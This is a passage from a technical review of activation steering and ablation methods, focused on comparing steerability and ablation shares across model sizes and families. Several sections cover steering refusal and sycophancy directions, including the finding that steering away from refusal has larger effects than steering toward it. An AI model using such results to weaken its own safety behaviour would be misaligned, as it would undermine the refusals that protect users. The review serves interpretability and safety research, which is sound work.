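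Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's variation is largely due to an extra normalization that it applies to the output of each block. That may not be the full explanation, because *Conditional Optimal Bridge* reports a coefficient of variation of only 5 to 13 percent in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model with the same design, compared with 51 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Both studies used TruthfulQA questions. Some of the difference could arise because Aparin and Gaintseva recorded the last token of the prompt, while the other study recorded the last token of a question and answer together.

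A token's position can matter even more than the model family. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far larger norm than the others. It acts as an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens in their prompts, the coefficient of variation was between 100 and 479 percent.

A norm averaged over all tokens can be misleading. Suppose 99 tokens have a norm of 100 and the first token has a norm of 5,000. The average is 149, so a steering vector set to 25 percent of the average would have about 37 percent of an ordinary activation's norm. Using the median, or leaving out the first token, avoids this problem.

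Norms varied less among model-generated tokens, the tokens that steering usually targets. The coefficient of variation was 11 to 21 percent in the six instruction-tuned models but 90 percent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Direction and length do different things

Researchers who rotate activations instead of adding a vector usually assume that an activation's direction, not its length, encodes a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 were almost as accurate as those trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance. This was true even in Gemma, where the lengths vary most.

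Length still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva steered every activation to the same cosine with the direction, either by adding a vector and letting the activation's length grow or by rotating the activation and keeping its length fixed. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The two methods gave similar results at low cosines. At a cosine of 0.7, keeping the length fixed raised perplexity much more and usually reduced accuracy more on a test of general knowledge.

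To isolate the effect of the norm, they multiplied the rotated activations by factors between 0.9 and 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, multiplying by 1.2 made perplexity about 1.8 times lower than leaving the norm unchanged. The steered behavior varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the factors.

They hypothesize that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for the other information in an activation. The geometry is consistent with this: rotating a perpendicular activation to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering vector shrinks its original component by 29 percent, while adding the vector leaves that component intact. But in most transformers each layer normalizes the activation before using it, so the steered activation's length doesn't affect the next component's input. Length matters only when later layers add their outputs, which change the direction of a longer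 activation less. The benefit may therefore come from diluting the later layers' outputs in response to an unusual input.

A steering result at high strength should therefore state both the angle and the change in norm. The same angle can still disturb different models by different amounts. At high cosines, perplexity rose more in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones.

Changes in norm do not explain all the differences between steering methods. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, restoring the original norms afterward made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserved the norms, but it did much more damage at high strength, even with the average cosine matched between the two methods. They attribute this to how each method distributes the change in direction across tokens.

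Steering the first token may be especially risky because its activation can have a very large norm. Adding a vector of fixed length barely turns such an activation, but steering by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other, which could disrupt the many attention heads that attend to that position. Relative strength carries the same risk because it scales the added vector with the activation's norm. This is a conjecture, but leaving the first token unsteered is an easy precaution.

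### Why random controls get weaker with width

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so researchers compare the direction they are studying with random directions at the same strength. This comparison still depends on the model's width, even when the strength of the push is set relative to the activation norm.

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. In a random unit vector with d coordinates, each squared coordinate therefore averages 1/d, and a coordinate has a typical size of 1/√d. Random directions do not favor any axis, so their cosine with any fixed direction also has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.011 at width 8,192.

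Suppose each model has a fixed readout, a direction along which movement makes the model more likely to agree with the user. If the capitulation direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the readout in both models, then steering at equal relative strength moves both activations along the readout by the same fraction of their norm. This is 16 times the movement from a typical random direction in the narrow model and 45 times in the wide one, since the ratio grows in proportion to √d. A researcher who reports this ratio, or the number of standard deviations by which the effect exceeds random effects, could mistake a consequence of width for a clearer representation of capitulation.

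The duplication test confirms that the ratio can change when the model's function does not. A random unit direction in the duplicated model consists of two unrelated halves, a and b, each with a length of about 1/√2. The model's components read only the average of the two copies, ½(a + b), which has a length of about ½. At relative strength c, the part of the push that they can read has a length of about

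c · √2‖h‖ · ½ = c‖h‖/√2

In the original model it was c‖h‖. The target direction keeps its full effect, so the ratio rises by a factor of about √2 even though the two models give identical outputs.

Random directions drawn from real activations are a fairer control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded activations from 10,000 short pieces of web text, paired them at random and took the difference within each pair. They averaged 30 of these differences and rescaled the result to length 1. They construct concept directions the same way, except that the random pairs have no concept in common.

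A control of this kind lies mostly in the dimensions that the activations use. In the duplicated model, every activation has the form (h, h), so the difference between any two activations also has two equal halves, and none of the push is lost. The control therefore has the same effect as in the original model, and the ratio is also the same.

In an ordinary model, the typical cosine between such a control and the readout depends on how many dimensions the activations use. If the differences are spread evenly over 50 dimensions that include the readout, the typical cosine is 1/√50, or about 0.14, at either width. The ratio can still grow if wider models use more dimensions, but it no longer grows merely because they have more coordinates.

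### Why small pushes may have no effect

A model's response is not proportional to the strength of the intervention in any of these units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer by increasing angles and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. It barely moved for small rotations, but moved more once the rotation passed a certain angle. Researchers call the range of angles with little effect an activation plateau.

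The response depends heavily on the direction. By one measure of change in the output, the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first defined the edge of the plateau with a single threshold, based on the typical response to random directions. They abandoned that threshold because the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive ones crossed it at very small angles. They then compared directions in pairs and set each pair's threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

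They also used this method to test mixtures of two directions. If only the overall size of a push mattered, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would leave the plateau at the same point as either one alone. For directions that represent concepts such as wealth or gender, their fitted curves imply that the mixture has to be pushed about 5 percent further to leave the plateau. For random differences between real activations, the gap was less than 1 percent. The result for concept directions held in six models from different families.

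Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as evidence that later layers correct small errors while remaining sensitive to meaningful signals. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness acquired in training. Under either interpretation, comparing models at a single strength can mislead. Suppose the plateau for a direction ends at 10 degrees in a small model and 18 degrees in a large one. At a relative strength of 0.25 (about 14 degrees), only the small model would respond, and a researcher might conclude that the large model does not use the direction. At a relative strength of 0.4 (about 22 degrees), both would respond.

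Depth alone may produce such a difference. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement, and a push at the halfway point of a deep model has more layers in which to fade than one at the halfway point of a shallow model. The strengths that produce visible steering can also be fairly high. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give examples in which Gemma-2-9B wrote recognizably steered text after rotations of 20 to 30 degrees at its second layer, equivalent to perpendicular pushes of relative strength 0.36 to 0.58.

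Researchers therefore need to test each model at a range of strengths, from too weak to have a visible effect to strong enough to make the text incoherent. They can then plot effect against relative strength and compare the models' effects at the same relative strength, as well as the relative strength each model needs to reach the same effect.

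## Whether steering effects can be compared across model sizes

Steering models at the same relative strength makes the interventions comparable. Researchers must still choose where to steer and how to measure the response, and studies that made these choices differently have reached opposite conclusions about the effect of model size.

### Reported trends in both directions

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering gets weaker as models grow. They tested the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on questions about refusing dangerous requests. For each layer they averaged the differences between activations for refusing and complying answers. They added the result to every token at one layer at a time and recorded how far the model's rate of refusing answers moved. To the largest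 effect in each model they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions.

The formula has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models. It can pass exactly through any three points that fall steeply and then level off, so a good fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. The curve gives 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. At 1 billion it gives 1.66, which is impossible because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

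Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in a larger model weakens the effect of steering. Another possible explanation is that the steering vectors were smaller relative to the activation norm in the 70-billion-parameter model. This could have happened because the researchers scaled each vector to the average length of the differences between paired activations, not to the activation norm.

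Measured steering effects also depend on how often a model refuses before steering. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a much larger effect than steering toward it. Ali and colleagues attribute this difference to safety training. If a model already refuses 95 percent of the time, steering can raise its refusal rate by only 5 percentage points, so thorough safety training can look like resistance to steering.

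*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite trend in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, steered toward simple concepts. The average change in the probability of a target word rose from 0.011 in the smallest model to 0.037 in the largest. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, but levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Billa also added differences of averages without scaling them relative to the activation norm.

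Researchers quoted in UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable." Their method, an early version of which appears in *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), adds a vector at every layer, with a coefficient that varies by concept and by model. Tuning the coefficient separately can give each model a suitable steering strength, but deeper models still receive more added vectors, which confounds the comparison across model sizes.

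### The audit of 17 models

The most careful test so far, an audit by Wu and colleagues, covers 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its main analysis of model size uses five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion.

A common default procedure adds the raw difference of averages at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient, then measures the probability of the first token of a target word. With this procedure, steering appeared to get stronger with each larger model in the series. As described earlier, the procedure gave the models different relative doses.

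Wu and colleagues justify their normalization by stating that the activation norm grows with model size, but in their own measurements the norm rises and falls as the Qwen3 models get larger. Correcting the dose by parameter count would therefore have been wrong for these models.

The corrected experiment used 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice. For each concept, Wu and colleagues averaged activations from a few sentences about it and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. They then steered the model on neutral prompts such as "My favourite ... is" and measured the change in

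log p(target words) − log p(control words)

For the Paris direction, the target words include "Eiffel" and "French", and the control words concern Tokyo. A concept passes if its direction raises the difference between the target and control words, the control's direction lowers it, and random directions do not raise it.

They first applied every push two-thirds of the way through the model, with a length equal to the activation norm. The share of concepts that passed varied erratically with model size. All five pass rates are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that they come from an initial set of eight concepts. If so, a single concept changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points, and some of the variation may be due to chance.

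The alternative is to choose the layer and steering strength separately for each model. Trying many combinations and reporting the best result would exaggerate the effect, because the best result is partly due to chance. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues tried three layers and five strengths, picked the best of the 15 combinations on three-quarters of the concepts, and measured its effect on the remaining quarter. They repeated this four times so that every concept was used once for scoring.

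| Qwen3 model | Pass-rate, fixed operating point | Pass-rate, held-out selection | Average effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

Steering worked best about 80 percent of the way through each model's layers, so the two-thirds setting had been too shallow for all of them. The best strength varied more across models than the best depth did.

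The best layer to steer also depends on the property. Ali and colleagues found that steering affected refusal most at about 40 percent of the depth. Billa found that steering Gemma-2-2B toward simple facts worked at layer 22 of 26 but had no effect at the middle layer. He attributes the difference to whether the concept at that layer is aligned with the model's output weights. A study that steered every model at its middle layer could therefore give a steerable model a score of zero.

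Steering strength also varies by concept. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports multipliers for sentiment concepts under RePS, a learned steering method, that range from 10 to 24 in Gemma-2-9B but from 1 to 8 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A multiplier that suits one concept in one model is therefore a poor guide to the right multiplier for another concept or model.

### Why "no detectable trend" is not invariance

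With held-out selection, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). The interval includes zero, so Wu and colleagues report no significant trend. They state that this does not show that steerability is the same at every size.

The possible size of the trend supports their caution. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so at the upper end of the interval the effect would rise by about 3.3 over that range, more than a quarter of the average effect of 12. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

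Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about size. It comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it reflects how the slope might change with other concepts but not the variation between training runs. That variation seems to be large, since the effect is 17.2 at 1.7 billion parameters and 6.9 at 4 billion. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but a wider interval, from about −3.7 to +4.3.

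To find the source of the apparent rise, Wu and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, combining raw or normalized strength with a fixed or held-out operating point. None of the four had a significant slope:

- Raw strength at a fixed operating point gave +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.
- Normalized strength with held-out selection gave +0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05.

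Wu and colleagues conclude that the rise depended on raw units, the first-token readout and the fixed operating point together, and that correcting any one of them removes it. The four versions support this only for the readout, because all of them used the log-probability difference, and none corrected the units or the operating point while keeping the first-token probability. The version that corrected only the readout, keeping raw strength and a fixed operating point, still came very close to a significant rise.

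The second interval, from −2.87 to +4.05, is also about eight times as wide as the one for the same slope in the main analysis. It is compatible with a steep rise, a steep fall or no trend. Wu and colleagues point out that they used three prompts per concept here instead of six. If the prompts are independent, halving their number should widen the interval by at most a factor of about 1.4, so other sources of variation probably contribute.

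Results from the larger models leave it unclear whether steering effects change with size. Steering had a clearly positive effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, so the effect does not vanish with size. But the effect in Qwen3-32B was only 4.9, lower than in any smaller Qwen3 model. Adding Qwen3-32B to the regression on averages would change the slope from +0.3 to about −0.7. Wu and colleagues leave it out of the trend because they searched only two layers and three strengths for the large models, with no strength below half the activation norm. A coarser search can miss a model's best layer and strength, which makes the model look harder to steer. Lower numerical precision is a less likely cause, because the effect in Qwen3-32B was 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at the other, with overlapping intervals.

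None of these studies tests for invariance. To support that claim, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a change per doubling is small enough to ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

### Summarizing a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the effect of steering against its strength. Wu and colleagues found that this curve rises, peaks at low or intermediate strength, and then falls as stronger steering disrupts the model's predictions. The peak occurs at different strengths in different models.

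To compare models, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. The initial slope measures sensitivity to a weak push. The peak is the most control that steering can achieve. The area under the curve rewards a model that responds over a wide range of strengths. These can rank the same models differently, as in an invented example where the effect is 0 without steering:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
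|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at relative strength 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect at 0.2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Effect at 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Effect at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Initial slope, per 0.1 of strength | **6** | 2 | 4 |
| Peak | 6 | **9** | 7 |
| Area under the curve | 1.3 | 1.4 | **2.1** |

The small model is the most steerable by initial slope, the medium one by peak and the large one by area. Comparing all three at a single strength doesn't resolve this, because which model is most steerable changes between strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

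The area also depends on where the researcher ends the curves. If they ended at 0.2, the areas would be 0.85, 0.65 and 0.75, and the small model would come first. The initial slope is close to zero on an activation plateau, even if the direction has a strong effect further along the curve.

For safety work, the peak effect is the relevant number when testing whether a developer could suppress a behavior at all. The initial slope is more relevant to small disturbances in normal operation. Publishing the whole curve lets readers check whether a conclusion about model size still holds with a different summary measure.

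### Probabilities, log-probabilities and pass-rates

A readout is the quantity that a researcher records as the response to steering. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a push adds 2 to the log-odds of one of them, log(p/(1 − p)). The change in probability depends on where the model starts:

| Probability before steering | Probability after steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.06 |
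| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

The push changes the log-odds by the same amount in every row. If larger models started closer to 0.5, steering would appear to get stronger with size when measured in probabilities. This could explain some of the rise in the default procedure. It could also explain some of Billa's trend, since larger Pythia models probably know more of the facts he tested.

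Log-probabilities avoid this problem, but they can change a lot with almost no effect on the text the model writes. If the probability of a word rises from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, its natural logarithm rises by 6.9, as much as the average effect in Qwen3-4B, but the model would still almost never write the word. The difference between the log-probabilities of the target and control words can also grow only because the control words become less likely.

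Strong steering makes the gap between log-probabilities and generated text easier to see. In one example, Wu and colleagues add the Paris direction while Llama-3.1-8B writes a short story. At a relative strength of 0.2, the story is fluent and mentions the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, it is little more than the word "Parisian" repeated. The lowest strength in their search was 0.25 for the smaller models and 0.5 for the large ones. The example covers only one prompt in one model, but it suggests that some of the measured effects come from strengths at which the model could no longer write normally.

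Pass-rates lose information about the size of an effect. Under the same fine search, Phi-3.5-mini had an average effect of 29.4 and a pass-rate of 0.83, while Ministral-8B had an average effect of 7.0 and a pass-rate of 0.96, so which model is more steerable depends on the measure. A few very responsive concepts can raise an average, whereas a pass-rate counts every concept equally. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects but 7.5 for abstract ideas. Sycophancy and deception are also abstract, so results for concepts such as cities and pianos may not predict how well they can be steered.

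Measuring steering over whole replies introduces another effect of model size. In *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, AE Studio steered Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models toward topics unrelated to the question. Sometimes a model began on the wrong topic, acknowledged the error and gave a more relevant answer while the steering continued. Larger models did this more often, though AE Studio calls the evidence preliminary because it tested few models. If the pattern holds, steering could affect a large and a small model equally on the first token, but the large one would look harder to steer by the end of the reply.

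A fair comparison across model sizes also has to account for steering's side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines several kinds of side effect into one score and compares steering with prompting the model for the behavior. In the two models it covers, no activation steering method was more effective than prompting without also causing more side effects. Adjusting the steering strength could make steering highly effective, but with more side effects. If each model's steering strength is chosen only to maximize the intended effect, the comparison may therefore be between a model with mild side effects and one with severe side effects.

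Billa's correction divides the gain on the target by how much the model's predictions change on 50 unrelated prompts. The resulting ratio can be compared across model sizes only if those prompts capture the relevant damage. They may not, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects among 67 behaviors in three models. Many were asymmetric, so steering one behavior could strengthen another while steering the second weakened the first.

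### Whether the effect is specific to the direction

Two models can show the same effect at the same relative strength for different reasons. One may respond to the particular direction, while the other responds similarly to many large perturbations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether the response depends on the particular direction by comparing directions of equal length.

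Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task followed by a question, but the answers were shuffled among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. The experiment tested whether a Function Vector, built by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads on prompts with correctly matched answers, could restore correct answers. The task was translating English into Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B and turning present-tense verbs into the past tense for Qwen2.5-7B.

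Their score divides the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by a reference gain. They obtained the reference gain by replacing the last token's activation at every remaining layer with the one from the properly matched prompt. A score of 0 means no gain, and 1 means the same gain as the reference.

| Direction, rescaled to the length of the task's own vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
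|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Another task's vector | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Difference between matched and shuffled prompts, same question | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average of such differences | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Random direction | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the vector for the task had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, another task's vector worked about as well as the correct one (0.665 and 0.544, with overlapping confidence intervals). The two models' raw effects differ moderately, but subtracting the score for the other task's vector leaves a strong task-specific effect in Llama (0.852) and none in Qwen (−0.121).

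In Qwen, the random direction scored well below the task's own vector, so with only random controls the vector would have seemed specific to the task. Directions that also came from real activations, or from another task, were more revealing controls.

The two models are close in size, so a large difference in parameter count cannot explain the contrast. The contrast also does not establish a general difference between Llama and Qwen models. Shih and colleagues picked one effective setting for each model, so the task, layer and strength also differ.

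They also found that the steering vector was much longer than the typical difference the task itself produced between matched and shuffled prompts, by a factor of 26 in Llama and 77 in Qwen. When they shrank the vectors to the length of that difference, the scores fell to 0.017 and 0.007. Successful steering at full strength therefore need not reproduce the state the model enters when it does the task normally, so a trend in steering effects across model sizes is limited evidence about how the models themselves use a representation.

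### Why steering vectors are unreliable

The same steering vector can have the intended effect on one input and the opposite effect on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates the causes in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets, each about one behavior or personality trait. For each dataset, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs of contrasting answers and tested it on 500 other prompts.

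Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. When the differences pointed the same way, the vector had a larger effect and moved fewer prompts in the wrong direction. The other is how well the vector separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

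Directional agreement is a promising check to run alongside a comparison of sizes. It has no units, and none of the three function-preserving changes discussed earlier affects it in the residual stream. Its chance level doesn't depend directly on width either. If n unit-length differences point in unrelated directions, their mean has a length of about 1/√n. This length equals the average cosine between the differences and their mean, so chance agreement for 250 pairs is about 0.06 at any width. Low agreement in a small model and high agreement in a large one would suggest that the steering vector describes the behavior better in the large model, not that the large model is more sensitive to it.

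Separation is harder to compare across widths. Braun measured it on the same activations used to compute the vector, so a comparison would require held-out examples, as would comparing AUROC.

How a steering vector is built can affect the results as much as the behavior it targets. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seem impossible to steer until the researcher slightly changes which tokens and layers supply the activations. If the usual method suits one model size better than another, that alone could create a trend across sizes. The wording of the training prompts seems to matter less. Braun tried seven versions, with or without instructions and worked examples, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well overall.

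Some of the variation in steerability carries over between models. Tan and colleagues found that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, with similar datasets steerable in both of the models they tested. Billa's results extend this to models of different sizes. He measured the share of prompts for which an intermediate activation, passed directly through the model's output weights, already gives the right word. This share, measured in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted which concepts would be easiest to steer in Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For these concepts, the order from easiest to hardest to steer is more stable across models than the size of any single effect. However, the concepts are simple facts with one-word answers, and nobody has shown that the same holds for sycophancy or deception.

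## The share of a behavior that disappears under ablation

A model may respond to a steering push that never arises in its normal operation, so researchers also ablate a component or direction to test whether the model relies on it. In 2024, for example, Arditi and colleagues concluded that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. Comparing such results across models requires measuring how much of the behavior the ablation removed.

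### The share and its floor

The ablation share is

share = (b − a) / (b − f)

where b is the rate of the behavior in the intact model, a is the rate after ablation, and f is the floor, the rate that would remain if the mechanism under study played no part. A share of 0 means that the ablation changed nothing, and a share of 1 means that it brought the behavior down to the floor.

In a real case, Jalal-Kamali (2026, *From Behavior to Mechanism*) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests that conflict mildly with values models commonly acquire in training, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. For 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction for this behavior from half of the requests, as a difference of averages, and removed it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. A second test swapped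 the two halves.

| | Clarifying questions, intact model | Direction removed | Random direction removed | Share, floor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 57% |
| Second test | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 78% |

Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but had little or no effect on the number of clarifying questions. The share is a net figure. In the first test, 14 requests stopped producing a clarifying question and 2 started producing one.

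Shares from samples of this size are imprecise. The counts imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 33 to 82 percent for the first test and 61 to 95 percent for the second. Two models tested on 50 prompts each would need to differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be clear.

The share also depends on the choice of floor. A floor of 0 assumes that Llama would never ask for clarification without this mechanism, but four of the other five models that Jalal-Kamali tested asked on 0 to 5 percent of the same requests. With a floor of 5 percent, the two shares rise to 65 and 88 percent. The difference is larger on a test with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. If ablation lowers accuracy from 98 to 60 percent, the share is 39 percent with a floor of 0 and 79 percent with a floor of 50 percent.

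For capitulation, a natural floor is the rate at which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user only repeats the question. A small model's answers may be less stable to begin with, so researchers need to measure this rate separately in each model.

### The link to causal mediation

Statisticians use nearly the same ratio, called the proportion mediated, in causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause according to the paths it takes. If a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, the proportion mediated is the part of its effect on strokes that passes through blood pressure, divided by its total effect on strokes.

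In the capitulation example, the cause is the user's objection, the outcome is a flip, and the mediator is the activation's component along the direction. The total effect of the objection is b − f, where b is the flip rate after an objection and f is the rate after a neutral question. To find a, the researcher leaves the objection in the prompt but sets the mediator to the value it would have had after the neutral question. The ablation share is then the proportion mediated.

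Ordinary ablation instead sets the mediator to zero, a value that no prompt may produce in practice. Suppose the component along the direction averages 8 after a neutral question and 10 after an objection. Undoing the objection's average effect on the component means lowering it by 2, but ablation lowers it by 10 on average.

Ablation can also change the floor. Suppose b is 40 percent, f is 10 percent and a is 25 percent, which gives a share of 50 percent. If the ablated model flips 20 percent of the time after a neutral question, the objection adds only 5 points to the flip rate, compared with 30 before ablation, so 83 percent of its effect has gone. Researchers can detect a changed floor by testing the ablated model on neutral prompts as well.

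Like the proportion mediated, the share is unstable when b is close to f. The two invented models below both have a true share of 50 percent:

| | b | f | True a | Share if measured a is 2 points too low | Share if measured a is 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent behavior | 60% | 10% | 35% | 54% | 46% |
| Rare behavior | 12% | 10% | 11% | 150% | −50% |

With 400 prompts, errors of 2 percentage points are common. The smallest models may barely show a behavior, in which case the share that disappears under ablation would be mostly noise. Including those models in an average could create a trend with model size in either direction.

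A share below 0 or above 1 can reflect a real effect. If the ablated component suppressed the behavior, removing it makes the behavior more frequent and the share negative. If ablation brings the behavior below the floor, the share exceeds 1. Clipping the share to the range from 0 to 1 would hide both cases, so it is better to publish b, a and f along with the share.

### When two models change places

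Even precise measurements can rank models differently, depending on how researchers express the change. Suppose ablation lowers the rate of sycophantic answers from 90 to 45 percent in model A and from 20 to 8 percent in model B, and the floor is 0:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before ablation | 90% | 20% |
| Rate after ablation | 45% | 8% |
| Ablation share | 50% | **60%** |
| Fall in percentage points | **45** | 12 |
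| Fall in log-odds | **2.40** | 1.06 |

Model B depends more on the removed component according to the share, but model A depends more according to the other two measures. If A is the larger model, the same data show dependence falling with size according to the share and rising with size according to the other two.

The share is the fraction of the model's existing sycophancy that ablation removes, whatever its original rate. The fall in percentage points is the relevant number for a developer who wants to know how many sycophantic answers an intervention would prevent. The fall in log-odds is the most natural choice if the component adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of the sycophantic answer.

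The floor can widen the gap between A and B. With a floor of 5 percent, A's share is 53 percent and B's is 80 percent. With a floor of 10 percent, B's share is 120 percent, because its rate after ablation is below the floor.

The share works best when the models show the behavior at similar rates before ablation, well above their floors. Researchers can sometimes arrange this by choosing different prompts for each model, such as harder questions for a larger model. But then a difference between the models' shares could come from the prompts.

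### What replaces the removed component

Later layers still read from an ablated component, so its output has to be replaced with something. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its value on a different prompt. The last two remove the information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

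The choice of ablation affects whether the share is function-invariant. In models such as GPT-2, each attention head's output includes a constant, and the attention block as a whole adds another. We can raise a head's constant by 10 and lower the block's by 10 without changing the model's outputs. If the head wrote 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the rest, it now writes 11 and 13. Zero ablation used to remove 1 or 3 and now removes 11 or 13, so the share can change even though the function hasn't. Mean ablation replaces 1 and 3 with 2, or 11 and 13 with 12, which is the same change. Resample ablation is also unaffected by the shift.

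Research on circuits has shown how much these details matter. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task on its own. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains, a score called faithfulness. With a floor of 0, faithfulness equals 1 minus the ablation share of everything outside the circuit.

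*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The circuit's score was the gap between its logits for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87 percent.

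Miller and colleagues varied the ablation while keeping the circuit the same. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating the circuit's components at every token position gave lower scores than keeping them at the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis keeps only the circuit's connections at the positions it specifies, and its median score was well over 100 percent.

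The order of averaging also changed the result. The original score averaged the gaps over all prompts and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues got much higher values when they took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98 percent, but the average of the ratios is 538 percent. On some real prompts the ratio reached tens of thousands of percent because the denominator was close to zero, which is the instability described above.

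They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether the circuit can both predict that a name comes next and select the right one. Mean ablation supplies the first piece of information and tests only the selection. Similarly, for safety properties, zero-ablating a layer might reduce capitulation by disrupting the model's ability to hold a conversation, while mean ablation over a set of conversations would leave more of that ability intact.

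*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, from which it extracted 75 circuits. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words by copying the word that had followed it the first time. The paper compared keeping only the connections in a circuit with the more common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit. Keeping the extra connections raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

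Makou and colleagues also found that the type of ablation can determine whether a small effect appears. They extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words. Under resample ablation, the connections unique to one frequency range helped slightly more with words from that range than with others. Under mean ablation, this advantage was no longer statistically significant in any model, and under zero ablation it almost vanished. But zero ablation also reduced the performance of models above 410 million parameters to near chance. Researchers who used zero ablation at every size could therefore mistake this general damage for a trend in the mechanism across model sizes.

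### Self-repair

A low share can mean that the component was unimportant, or that later components made up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues give a minimal example in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). A component x passes on an input u, and a later component adds nothing if x is working but adds u if x is missing. The output is u in both cases, so ablating x has no effect, even though x supplied the entire output in the intact model.

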